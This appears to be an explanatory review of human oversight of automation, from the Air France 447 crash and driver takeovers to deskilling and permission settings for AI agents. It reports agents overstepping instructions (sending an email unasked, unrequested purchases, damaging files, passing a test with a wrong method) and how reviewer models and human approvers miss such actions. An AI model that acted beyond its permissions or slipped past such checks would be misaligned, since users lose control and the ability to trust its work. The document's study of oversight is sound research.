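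According to the BEA, a brief loss of airspeed readings in cruise does not endanger a flight as long as the pilots maintain the aircraft's speed, thrust and nose angle. But this aircraft was rolling in turbulence, and the startled copilot made large corrections. He also pulled the nose up to 11 degrees within ten seconds. The aircraft climbed from 35,000 feet to about 38,000, lost speed, and in less than a minute was outside the limits of safe flight.

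Both copilots quickly noticed that they had lost their airspeed readings. The one not flying read out the change to alternate law, saw that they were climbing and told his colleague several times to descend. But neither called for the unreliable-airspeed procedure. A stall warning then sounded continuously for 54 seconds, and neither mentioned it. The copilot at the controls applied full thrust and kept pulling the nose up. The BEA thinks he may have believed they were flying too fast and may not have understood that the aircraft could stall in alternate law.

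The flight director probably misled the copilot further. Its two bars on the display show pilots where to point the nose. The bars had disappeared, but four seconds before the long stall warning they came back by themselves, in a mode that aimed for a climb of 1,400 feet a minute. Nobody mentioned the new mode, and the copilot seems to have tried to follow the bars.

When the captain returned, about a minute and a half after the autopilot disconnected, the aircraft was falling at roughly 10,000 feet a minute. Within seconds the stall warning stopped, although the aircraft was still stalled. Whenever the measured airspeed was below 60 knots, the computers were designed to reject the measurement that triggered the warning. Lowering the nose, which was the right response, made the measurement valid and set off the warning again. At least twice, the copilot reacted by raising the nose, which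 silenced the warning. The aircraft hit the sea 4 minutes and 23 seconds after the autopilot disconnected.

The BEA found that the engines worked normally and the control surfaces moved as the pilots commanded. It criticises how the automation handed over control, though it does not list too much automation as a cause. The computers had detected the inconsistent speeds but displayed no message about them. Instead, the pilots saw a series of messages about the consequences, which made one fault look like several. The BEA also criticises the flight director and the stall warning.

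It also lists human and organisational causes. The copilots had not practised manual flying at high altitude, and they coordinated poorly under stress. Crews in earlier incidents had also doubted the stall warning and failed to carry out the emergency manoeuvre for unreliable airspeed, but neither the industry nor its regulators had dealt with this. Those crews kept their aircraft under control, so the design did not make a crash inevitable. But their reactions suggest that the crew of flight 447 was not unusual in misunderstanding the situation.

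The missing message supports Norman's case for better feedback, and the lack of practice fits Bainbridge's warning about manual skill.

### What makes takeovers safer

When a warning comes earlier, drivers take over more slowly but still have more time left to act. In an experiment by Shahini and others, included in a review by Liang and colleagues, raising the time budget from 5 to 10 seconds lengthened the average takeover time from 2.05 to 2.60 seconds. This left drivers 7.4 seconds to steer or brake instead of 2.95.

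Liang and colleagues compared the time budgets recommended in ten experiments. On average, these were 6 seconds longer than the average takeover time. But in eight of the ten, the recommended budget was at least as long as the longest one tested, so an even longer one might have been better. A warning can also come too early, because drivers who see no problem may mistake it for a false alarm.

Cars also have to detect the problem in time. At 70 miles an hour, a car must recognise a problem from 313 metres away to give a 10-second warning. That is easy for a motorway exit on a map but much harder for a crashed car around a bend.

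Since no single time budget suits everyone, Liang and colleagues propose that the car predict how long the driver will need and add a buffer. A driver holding a phone would then get an earlier request than one watching the road. Liang (2026) develops this idea further in *Adaptive Takeover Time Budgets in Conditionally Automated Driving*. In one experiment described in the 2025 review, 4 seconds was the shortest buffer that kept collisions within the researchers' limit. But Zhang and colleagues found that takeover times varied more in conditions where the average was longer (a correlation of 0.82), so distracted drivers may need a larger buffer as well as a longer predicted time.

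Their meta-analysis also measured how much other changes affect takeover time:

| Change | Average effect on takeover time |
|---|---|
| Sound instead of a visual signal alone | 1.41 s shorter |
| Vibration instead of a visual signal alone | 1.41 s shorter |
| Second takeover instead of the first | 1.00 s shorter |
| Any takeover request instead of none | 0.58 s shorter |
| A request that drivers can anticipate | 0.54 s shorter |
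| A signal that shows where the hazard is | Close to zero |
| Lights at the edge of vision that show the state of the automation or the surroundings | Close to zero |

The estimated benefits of sound, vibration and anticipation are each based on five or fewer studies. In the model that adjusted for other differences, adding sound shortened takeover time by only about half a second. A second takeover is faster partly because the driver has just learned to expect one, so a single practice session may be less helpful months later.

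A later analysis of 51 studies, *Systematic review and meta-analysis of take-over time from automated driving*, reports that takeover alerts shorten takeovers by 65 percent and that head-up displays, which project information into the driver's view of the road, shorten them by 15 percent. The figure for alerts is hard to reconcile with the table, where alerts save 0.58 seconds, or about a fifth of the average takeover time. The two analyses also differ on traffic, which shortens takeovers in the later one. The estimated effect of an alert evidently depends a lot on which experiments researchers include and what they compare the alert with.

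There is less evidence about displays that show the current mode. Sarter and Woods suggested having fewer modes, marking each change with a sound or a vibration, and showing what the automation has done and will do next, but they said that research on such measures had barely begun. The lights in the table did not make drivers take over faster, but they might have helped drivers understand what the car was doing, which takeover time does not measure. The copilot of flight 447 took the controls almost immediately, so a better display would have helped him only by changing what he did next.

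## Whether people stay able to step in

The copilot of flight 447 took the controls at once but could not use them well. Whether people can step in depends on their attention, which can lapse within minutes, and their skills, which can fade or fail to develop over months.

### Hidden errors in an agent's work

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) tested how well people notice errors when nothing alerts them. In the study, 36 people supervised a coding agent, a program that writes and edits code by itself. Each person did six short Python tasks in two rounds of three. In each round, the agent wrote correct code for one task, code that visibly failed for another, and code with a hidden defect for the third. Everyone had to run an automatic check, which the code with hidden defects passed. The instructions explained that the check covered only basic functions.

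In one task, the agent had to keep a running total of a member's charges, and its code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the task's own example might not have exposed this, but testing a charge with an equal refund would have.

Participants fixed 28 of 71 hidden defects, or 39 percent. In 34 of the other 43 cases (79 percent), they rated their confidence in the finished code at 4 or 5 out of 5. They were only slightly more confident when they had fixed the defect, so their confidence barely indicated whether they had missed one.

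In 65 of the 71 cases, people went beyond the required check, but in 23 they did only something general, such as rerunning an example or asking the agent to look over its own code. In 35 cases they produced evidence that could have exposed the defect, but in five of those they didn't understand what it meant.

Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it, though part of the difference may be time spent repairing it. Eye movements and heart measurements did not reliably distinguish the tasks where participants caught the defect from those where they missed it. This is discouraging for adaptive automation based on bodily signals, which would need to detect poor checking to hand work back to people at the right time.

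A visible failure may make people more careful, but perhaps not for long. Participants resolved 12 of 24 hidden defects that came directly after a visible failure (the paper's overall totals imply 13), but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. Dissanayake and colleagues call the result suggestive, and the groups are very small, since the 24 tasks come from 12 people and the 11 from six. If the effect of a failure simply wore off, detection should have returned to about 39 percent, its level when the hidden defect came before the visible failure in a round. The drop to 9 percent suggests that chance played a part, although a correct task straight after a failure could also leave people more trusting than they were before the failure.

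The share of hidden defects that participants resolved rose from 28 to 51 percent after they saw how their first-round solutions had performed. They recognised more of the defects, though they did not check more often. People who supervise agents at work rarely see results so soon. One participant also suspected a trap after seeing the first results, which people at work have less reason to do.

### What people learn when AI does the work

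Anyone who takes over from a coding agent has to understand the code. Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026), in *(Im)Paired Programming*, had 54 students build a web version of a game like tic-tac-toe. Some used an agent that edited their code, and others used a chatbot that gave only short, generic snippets. Those with the agent finished sooner and built more accurate games, but they did much worse on questions about their own code.

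Everyone then had to extend the game without the agent. People who had used the agent did only slightly better, although they started with better code. After Balepur and colleagues adjusted for the quality of the first version, the agent's users did worse. This doesn't quite prove that the agent harmed them, because people who built an equally good game without it were probably more skilled in ways that a short background quiz can't measure.

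People also remember less of the code when they work with AI. According to *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026), 85 percent of 26 students who worked without AI could accurately recall a line of code right after the session, compared with 48 percent of 29 who had AI. In a later test, 41 percent of the AI group could not recall any line, compared with 4 percent of the others.

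Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested whether people learn a new skill while using AI. They randomly assigned 52 programmers to work with or without an AI chatbot on two tasks using Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once. None of the programmers had used Trio before. They had up to 35 minutes, then took a quiz without AI.

The AI group scored an average of 4.15 points lower out of 27, a difference of 0.74 standard deviations (95% confidence interval roughly 0.2 to 1.3, given the group sizes). Anthropic, where Tamkin works, reports a slightly larger gap, with averages of 50 percent for the AI group and 67 percent for the other group. The AI group took about 23 minutes, compared with 25 for the other group, which was not a significant difference.

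The gap was widest on debugging, the skill people need most when an agent's code is wrong. Shen and Tamkin attribute this to the extra practice people got without AI, since they ran into more errors (a median of three, compared with one for people with AI) and had to solve them alone.

Scores in the AI group depended heavily on how people used the chatbot:

| Use of the chatbot | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
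|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then had it write the code | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Had it debug or check their code repeatedly | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Had it write code, then asked questions about it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |

The people in the last three rows scored about as well as those without AI, or better, which suggests that using AI doesn't have to prevent learning. But participants chose how to use the chatbot, and those who asked for explanations may have been more curious or more able from the start. Existing differences between participants may also explain why, in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people who asked for AI help with logic puzzles did worse once the help was gone.

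Shen and Tamkin's experiment lasted about an hour, and participants earned a flat fee for finishing as fast as they could. They had less reason to learn Trio than someone whose job depends on it. The experiment also shows that participants learned a new skill more slowly, not that they lost one they already had.

The evidence over longer periods is mostly correlational. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) follows 10,419 users of Codeforces, a competitive programming site, from 2018 to 2025. Stronger signs of AI use were associated with slower growth in skill, except among users who had appeared on the rosters of two elite contests. AI may have slowed the others down, or people who were already progressing slowly may have turned to AI. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) explains why stronger evidence is hard to get. Controlled experiments can measure learning, but not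 at the scale of current AI use. Usage records cover that scale but don't show what people have learned.

### Experienced doctors before and after AI

Studies of colonoscopy come closer to testing whether experts lose a skill they already have. In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera to look for adenomas, which are growths that can turn into cancer. AI can mark suspicious spots on the screen.

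*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 doctors at four Polish centres who had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The centres introduced AI in late 2021 and then used it only on some days. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI from about three months before its introduction with those from about three months after.

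*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors in Norway through 5,013 colonoscopies. The doctors worked first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The study measured how often they found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres. Norway's national registry uses this measure instead of adenoma detection because it doesn't require laboratory results.

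| Share of colonoscopies with a finding | Unaided, before AI | With AI | Unaided, after AI arrived |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, experienced doctors | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norway, experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The Polish doctors' detection rate without AI fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Budzyń and colleagues suspect that doctors who get used to AI become less motivated and less focused without it. If so, the doctors may have kept their skill but looked less carefully.

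AI may not have caused the fall. The study had no comparison group of centres without AI. Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, so the centres took more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second. The later patients may have differed in ways the researchers could not adjust for. The rate also fell most at the two centres where it had started highest, so the fall could partly be a return to normal after an unusually good few months. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, adds that the study has no data on how long the doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which could strongly affect what they found.

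The results with AI are another reason for doubt. Randomised trials have found that AI raises the adenoma detection rate by about 8 percentage points on average, yet the Polish doctors found adenomas less often with AI than they had without it a few months earlier. Either the doctors had become worse even with AI's help, or the later patients had fewer adenomas to find. Budzyń and colleagues favour the first explanation, and suggest that earlier trials may have exaggerated AI's benefit because the doctors working without it had already become less careful from using it.

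Advanced adenomas matter more for cancer, and the number found per colonoscopy hardly changed (0.062 before and 0.063 after). Any loss therefore seems to have been mainly in detecting less dangerous growths, though advanced ones were too rare for the study to rule out a moderate change.

The Norwegian trial found no significant loss in polyp detection after doctors stopped using AI. Among experienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp were 0.93 times what they had been before AI (95% confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12), compared with 0.69 times for adenomas in Poland. A loss as large as the Polish estimate is therefore unlikely among experienced doctors, but a smaller one is possible. The result for inexperienced doctors is harder to interpret because they were still learning. Their colonoscopies in the last phase took place, on average, 17 months after those in the first, so improvement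 with practice could have hidden a loss.

Both studies could be right, because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days while the Norwegians had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest from this that the harm may be temporary. The Norwegian measure also excluded polyps smaller than 5 millimetres, which inattentive doctors may be more likely to miss. Pedersen and colleagues mention a three-year study by Okumura and others in which unaided detection did not decline after AI was introduced, but growing experience could have offset a loss there too.

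### Pilots who rarely fly by hand

In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues had 16 airline pilots fly a Boeing 747-400 simulator with different amounts of automation. According to the Flight Safety Foundation's *Use It or Lose It*, the pilots could still scan their instruments and control the aircraft well, even if they said they seldom practised. They had more trouble with tasks that required thinking, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display.

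Casner told Inside Science that people learn hand-eye skills through repetition and that "once you learn them well they tend to stick around". Cognitive skills require a person to stop and think about the situation.

The finding about manual control is disputed. *Flying the Needles* (2016), which tested 126 airline pilots on a manual approach to landing, concludes that automation erodes fine-motor flying skills. The study is much larger than Casner's, but long-haul crews make only a few flights a month, so some of their skill loss could come from flying seldom rather than from automation.

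### Whether overseeing wears down the overseer

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that "oversight degrades the overseer". Agents can take damaging or irreversible actions, and neither testing them beforehand nor checking their output afterwards catches every error, so a person has to supervise them as they work. But an agent produces plans, explanations and requests for approval faster than a person can study them. The supervisor gets tired and takes shortcuts, such as trusting an explanation because it reads well. Experts also get less practice at the underlying work, and beginners may never learn it.

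So far this is Bainbridge's argument applied to agents. Mitchell and colleagues add a feedback loop, which arises because developers often train AI systems on people's reactions. If tired supervisors approve whatever reads smoothly, training will favour agents whose plans read smoothly, and supervisors will find it even harder to spot a bad plan.

The evidence supports some steps of this argument better than others. People miss errors while feeling confident, and they learn less when AI does the work for them. The evidence that experts lose existing skills is mixed. The feedback loop is plausible, but Mitchell and colleagues present it as a possibility and don't test it.

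None of these studies tests the slogan directly, because none measures how well people oversee agents before and after months of doing so. In the one experiment that tested oversight twice, people improved, but they received feedback and the experiment lasted only one session. *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience* (2026) surveyed programmers, who reported that with AI they less often stepped through code with a debugger and more often lost track of what their code was supposed to do. But they said they found and fixed bugs about as often as without AI, so they may not be losing all the practice that oversight needs.

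Mitchell and colleagues expect some critics to say that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine only returns results for a person to judge, whereas an agent acts, and that agents are changing too fast for people to keep up. But the improvement in Dissanayake's second round suggests that people can adapt quickly if they find out what they missed.

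### Skills that people may no longer need

Another reply is that some lost skills don't matter. Few people mind that they can no longer do long division quickly. Shen and Tamkin take a similar view of remembering syntax, which they expect to matter less as AI writes more code. They left code-writing questions out of their quiz because anyone can correct a syntax error with a quick search.

A better machine can even make up for a complete loss of oversight. The share of tasks that end with an uncaught error is

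agent's error rate × (1 − share of errors the supervisor catches)

If an agent makes an error in 10 percent of tasks and its supervisor catches 39 percent of them, as in Dissanayake's experiment, about 6.1 percent of tasks end with an uncaught error. If a better agent errs in only 1 percent of tasks, no more than 1 percent can end that way, even if its supervisor catches nothing.

This calculation assumes that all errors are equally harmful. If each of the better agent's errors does more than about six times as much damage, the supervisor's lost skill makes things worse overall. The calculation also measures results and leaves out control, since people who can't judge or do the work can't take it back even if the machine rarely fails.

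A skill is safe to lose only if nobody needs it to check the machine or take over from it. Remembering syntax is probably safe to lose because a programmer can look it up, but the ability to debug is not. Pilots don't need to track their position without a map until the map display fails, and then they may not have time to relearn how.

Dissanayake's results suggest that programming skill still matters for oversight. Beginners in Python resolved 17 percent of hidden defects, intermediate programmers 39 percent and advanced ones 57 percent, while experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. There were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, and they rated their own ability. If this pattern holds, people who supervise agents will still need to practice programming.

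### Whether regular practice helps

Mitchell and colleagues recommend that people regularly work without AI, or alternate between working with and without it, but they don't test this. Aviation bodies give similar advice, which is sensible but isn't evidence that practice works. *Collaborative Work with Highly Automated Marine Navigation Systems* quotes guidance from the International Air Transport Association that continuous use of automation could make pilots slower to recover an aircraft, and notes that guidelines now recommend regular manual flying. The US Federal Aviation Administration also wants pilots to maintain their manual skills, according to *AI-induced deskilling in orthopedic surgery*.

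The evidence does not yet show that periodic manual practice keeps people able to take over months later. Short returns to manual control improved monitoring in one laboratory experiment but not significantly in another, and both tested people within a short period. After AI arrived, the Polish doctors did 648 of their 1,382 colonoscopies (47 percent) without it, and their unaided detection rate still fell. If AI caused that fall, alternating between aided and unaided work was not enough to prevent it.

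Practice also has to involve the skill that is fading. Casner's pilots had largely kept their ability to control the aircraft by hand, but they found it harder to keep track of its position. Flying by hand with the map display on gives a pilot practice at controlling the aircraft but not at tracking its position.

A trial could randomly assign doctors who use AI either to use it every day or to work without it for one week a month. Some of the unaided weeks could include feedback on what the doctor had missed, to test whether feedback makes the practice more effective. After a year, all the doctors would do colonoscopies without AI for a period. The trial would need about 820 of these unaided colonoscopies in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference as large as the Polish one, and more in practice, because results from the same doctor tend to be alike.

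## AI agents: approving each step, setting rules or letting them run

An AI agent may read files, run commands and send messages dozens of times to carry out one request. The person supervising it can step in only if they have the skill to judge these actions and an opportunity to do so. How often they get that opportunity depends on the agent's permission settings, so anyone who uses an agent has to choose a level of automation or accept the default.

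### Five roles for the user

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines an agent's autonomy by the role left to the user. In its example, an agent can browse the web, run code and write documents, and a user asks it to explain how generative AI has affected the US economy since 2022.

| User's role | What happens | Control the user must have |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | The user plans the research, and the agent helps on request, for example with search terms | Planning the work, and starting or approving each action |
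| Collaborator | The user and the agent edit a shared plan and divide the work | Taking over the agent's work at any point |
| Consultant | The agent plans and does most of the work, and asks what the user wants it to explore | Giving detailed feedback |
| Approver | The agent works alone unless it gets stuck or needs approval | Approving consequential actions, and choosing which ones need approval |
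| Observer | The agent produces the whole report alone | An emergency off switch |

Feng and colleagues treat the level of autonomy as a design choice, separate from how capable the agent is. A designer can require even a very capable agent to consult its user before each action, or let a weak one run alone on a simple task. They think the risks of the highest level may outweigh its benefits in most cases. Their exceptions are closed test environments and work so complex that a person's involvement would make the result worse.

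Users lose different kinds of control at different points on this scale. A collaborator can take over the work, but a consultant may only be able to pause the agent and ask for changes. An approver still makes some decisions, but not ones such as which dataset to analyse. An observer can only stop the agent completely.

Some products offer these roles as settings. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has a manual mode that asks the user before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network. In its auto mode, a second AI model reviews actions instead, according to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*. In Amazon's Bedrock Agents, users can approve a proposed action or take it back and change its details before it runs, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026).

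*PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a scientific computing platform where, by default, an AI agent can work freely in the user's own project folders. The agent must ask before making changes elsewhere and before submitting any workflow (a set of computing jobs). It never has to ask before reading logs or documentation.

Someone who approves nearly every action is closer to Feng's operator than to the approver, who signs off only on consequential ones. But this control is only nominal if the user approves everything without checking, like the nurse with forty dose recommendations. To detect this, *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends measuring how long reviewers take and how often they edit or reject proposals, and inserting harmless but incorrect proposals to see whether reviewers notice.

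### The case for each arrangement

Approving every action lets people stop a mistake before it does damage. It also preserves their authority, which they may value even when the agent does well. *Assistant or Actor?* (Pochampally, An and Chen, 2026) reports a study in which 20 computer science students gave five everyday tasks to an agent called OpenClaw. One task was to write to a professor, and the agent sent the email without showing it to the students first. They rated their wish for the agent to ask before acting at 4.65 out of 5 on this task, compared with 2.40 to 2.85 on the others. All 20 mentioned the missing confirmation as a risk.

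Most of them thought the email itself was adequate or good. One student had told the agent to send the email but still thought the agent should have waited for a person to review it. Pochampally and colleagues call this "delegation regret", meaning regret that an agent acted without permission even though it acted competently.

Students also rated the email the least successful task (3.70 out of 5, against 4.30 or more for the others), so its quality may explain some of their discomfort. They wanted the agent to ask before doing something that another person would see and that they could not undo, but had much less need for it to ask before searching a folder, which is an argument against having it ask about everything.

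Frequent prompts also wear people out. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, users had let actions go ahead without prompts, often because they would otherwise have had to answer hundreds in a session. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files. Some reports evidently involved both problems. Because the reports cover only cases where agents damaged files, they don't show how often approval prevents damage.

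Standing rules could reduce the burden of approving each step. The user decides once, before the work starts, and the rule applies as strictly to later actions as to the first. Deciding in advance also avoids the problems that Bailey's students seem to have had when they decided about automation while doing something else. Because the user writes the rules, fewer interruptions don't necessarily mean less control.

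Rules are difficult to write because they have to cover situations their authors haven't seen. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), based on interviews with software practitioners and a survey, found that practitioners' permission decisions depend on the scope and risk of the action, the task and the environment. They also care whether an action matches what they wanted and whether they can undo it. A rule about deleting files treats a temporary copy and the only copy of a thesis alike. More detailed rules could distinguish between them but would take longer to write.

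*How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) surveyed 21 proposed systems for setting permissions and compared them with five commercial agents. It found large gaps in usability, transparency and user control.

The third option is to have another model review each action. Unlike a person, it does not get tired, and unlike a fixed rule, it can compare an action with what the user asked for. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) describes such a reviewer. It sees the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so the agent cannot talk it into approving something. It first runs a quick check to flag suspicious actions, then reasons about the flagged ones in a slower second check.

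The first check alone blocked 8.5 percent of harmless actions in a sample of 10,000 from Anthropic's staff. Adding the second check reduced this to 0.4 percent, but the reviewer also missed more dangerous actions.

The full system missed 17 percent of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond its instructions. With so few cases, the true rate could be anywhere from about 9 to 30 percent. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. Anthropic acknowledges in the same article that the system is "not a drop-in replacement for careful human review" when the stakes are high.

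### All three in one experiment

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) compared the three arrangements in August 2026 with 113 participants who did not work in software. Each supervised a simulated assistant that proposed 18 actions during a scripted day of email, travel and errands. The tasks required 11 of these actions. The other seven went beyond the request, such as reading the user's private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass.

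One group decided whether to allow each action. In a second group, a model allowed eight actions and referred the other ten to the user, including all seven that nobody had requested. People in the third group first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information. Five actions fell outside these categories and went ahead automatically.

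| | Approve every action | Automatic review | Standing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Unrequested actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Unrequested actions that people approved when asked | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Time spent on permissions | 142 s | 120 s | 129 s |

After statistical adjustment, standing rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than step-by-step approval (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1) and 14.5 points less than automatic review (3.2 to 25.8). Only the first difference remained significant after a strict correction for multiple comparisons. Rules reduced the number of prompts, but when Yan included the time people spent setting the rules, the saving was about 13 seconds and could easily have been due to chance.

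Most of the rules left the decision until the assistant asked. Of the 140 rules people set, 114 were "ask", 16 were "never" and 10 were "allow". Under these rules, the assistant took 148 unrequested actions, 133 of which users had approved when it asked. "Never" would have been the best rule for private information because no task required access to it, but people had no way of knowing that when they set the rule, and 23 of 35 chose "ask".

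These people still had to decide because they had chosen "ask", but that doesn't explain why they approved more than the other groups did. Part of the difference in approval rates arose because people who had chosen "never" for a category got no prompts about it, which left a more permissive group to answer those prompts. The difference in blocking needs another explanation, because it includes everyone and counts whatever "never" stopped. People who had already set rules may have felt protected and read the prompts less carefully. An experimenter could test this by having people write rules and then asking them about every action anyway.

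Yan also recruited extra people for the rules group after random assignment ended. These additions don't seem to explain the result, since the gap between the rules and step-by-step approval groups was 25.0 points in the original random sample, although only 16 people in that sample set rules.

Blocking fewer unrequested actions isn't necessarily a failure, because users may want some of them. One of the seven actions was a call to the airport to confirm the flight, and 30 of the 34 people asked to approve each action allowed it, perhaps because they thought it was a good idea. The pattern holds without the call, with approval rates for the other six actions of 32 percent with step-by-step approval, 40 percent with automatic review and 61 percent with standing rules. But people who agree to a useful extra action are exercising control, even if this is counted as weaker protection in the experiment.

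The automatic review shows how protecting users can conflict with giving them a say. If the model had blocked all ten actions that it referred to the user, no unrequested action would have gone through, but three actions that the tasks required would also have been blocked. Users would have had the best protection in the experiment but the least say in what the agent did. Participants reported high control in all three groups, with no reliable differences between them, so their sense of control did not indicate how much overreach they had stopped.

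Yan assigned actions to categories before the experiment. Standing rules might protect people less outside it, where software has to decide which category an action belongs to. In a separate test with rules set to "never", an AI classifier let through 14 percent of the tools in forbidden categories and wrongly blocked 4 percent of the others.

### Watching an agent on manipulative websites

Permission prompts are harder to answer well when a website is designed to mislead. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, built 16 mock websites, each containing one "dark pattern", a design that manipulates people's choices, such as a pre-ticked box that shares the user's data. Twenty-two people did the tasks on eight of the sites themselves and watched recordings of OpenAI's Operator, an agent that uses a web browser, doing the tasks on the other eight. They could pause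 the recording, let it play to approve the agent's actions, or skip the task to reject them.

Across the 16 tasks, people avoided the manipulation an average of 72 percent of the time when working alone and 85 percent when watching the agent. They did better with the agent on ten tasks, equally well on four and worse on two. (The paper reports an improvement on 14, apparently counting the ties.) Each of these rates comes from only about 11 people.

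Much of the benefit probably came from the agent. In an earlier phase without human supervision, Operator avoided the manipulation on 11 tasks and stopped to ask for confirmation on the other five. People watching it avoided the manipulation about 98 percent of the time on those 11 tasks, but only 54 percent of the time on the five where the agent had left the decision to a person. That was still better than the 33 percent people managed alone on the same five.

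Watching an agent also narrowed people's attention. They reported noticing no manipulation on 66 percent of the tasks they watched, compared with 59 percent of those they did themselves. Several looked only at the product the agent had picked, including one who said, "I did not even see other ones."

In interviews, people were happy to let the agent fill in forms or search through settings, but wanted to choose products and make spending decisions themselves. They were frustrated when the agent picked one of several reasonable options without consulting them. Tang and colleagues conclude from the interviews, not from comparable ratings of control, that supervising the agent lowered people's sense of control. People also couldn't redirect the agent in the recordings, so a live agent that accepted corrections might have left them feeling more in control.

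### How experienced users supervise

People who use agents at work can change how they supervise them as they gain experience. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, February 2026) analysed how people used Claude Code when manual approval was still the default. People with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20 percent of sessions, while those with around 750 sessions did so in over 40 percent.

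More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of turns, compared with 5 percent for people with about ten sessions of experience. (A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted.) Anthropic takes this as a sign that people move from approving each action to watching and stepping in when necessary. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* says the same figures show that experienced users grant more freedom but don't intervene much more often. Both interpretations fit, because the rate nearly doubled but about nine in ten turns still ran without interruption.

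The increase in interruptions may have causes other than better supervision. Someone who approves each action can refuse a bad one at the prompt, so they have less need to interrupt. According to the study, experienced users may also take on harder tasks, which need more input. Users who reach 750 sessions liked the product enough to keep using it, so they may have differed from other users from the start.

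Users also interrupt agents for reasons other than correcting them. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, 32 percent supplied missing technical context or corrected the agent, 17 percent happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7 percent happened because the user already had enough help to carry on alone. The study doesn't measure how many errors people caught or missed, so its experienced users could be overlooking the same kind of hidden defects as the programmers Dissanayake studied.

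Passi and Singh, in *The Oversight Fallacy*, argue that being able to intervene is of little use unless people understand the system, can see what it is doing and have real control over it. They observed a biology laboratory testing agents on the analysis of fly movements. One agent was supposed to calculate an average for each fly and then average those results, but it used a single fly to represent the whole group. The answer still passed the test because that fly happened to be close to the group's average. Someone watching the agent could have missed the error unless they knew the method and checked that step. Detailed instructions given in advance might have prevented it, but Passi and Singh note that writing them takes much of the effort that delegation was supposed to save.

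The agent can also stop itself to ask for clarification. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code did this more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than people interrupted it. This resembles an adaptive system that returns work to a person when it needs help. According to the study, though, the agent may ask unnecessary questions or stop at the wrong moments.

Anthropic concludes that regulators should not require human approval for every action, because this would create friction without necessarily making agents safer. The usage data support the point about friction, since many people turn off approvals once they know the product. But the data don't show that watching and interrupting an agent is as safe as approving each action. Anthropic also sells agents, so it benefits from fewer approval requirements.

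### Making automatic review the default

On August 14, 2026, Anthropic made automatic review the default mode for new Claude Code sessions on several of its plans (Hall, 2026, in *PSA*). Users who had already set a different default kept it. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) explains why the company made the change, and an October update announced the same change for most of the company's other Claude apps. Most of the evidence comes from Anthropic's tests of its own product, although outside firms ran some of them.

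The evidence on speed is the weakest. Among business customers that adopted automatic review, its users submitted about 25 percent more pull requests, which are code changes proposed for merging into a project. These users chose the mode, so they may already have been more productive or had more work that an agent could do unattended. The figure also doesn't measure the quality of the changes. Fewer interruptions could plausibly save time, but a fair estimate would require assigning the mode at random.

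Anthropic reports that users approved 97 percent of permission prompts, up from the 93 percent it reported in March. The high rate alone doesn't show carelessness, because careful users would also approve 97 percent of actions if 97 percent were harmless. Users rejected 39 percent of the plans the agent presented, so they don't approve everything, though a plan also gives them more to disagree with.

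In a controlled test, Anthropic paid 1,053 testers to work with an AI agent in a practice environment, and in each session replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Testers refused the command in 143 cases, or 13.6 percent. Automatic review blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 percent. Testers caught only six that automatic review missed, so a system in which either could block a command would have blocked 943.

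The testers refused about 17 percent of prompts early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more. At least within a session, this fits Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi's argument that oversight wears people down. It could also mean that the people who got through the most prompts had been clicking fastest all along.

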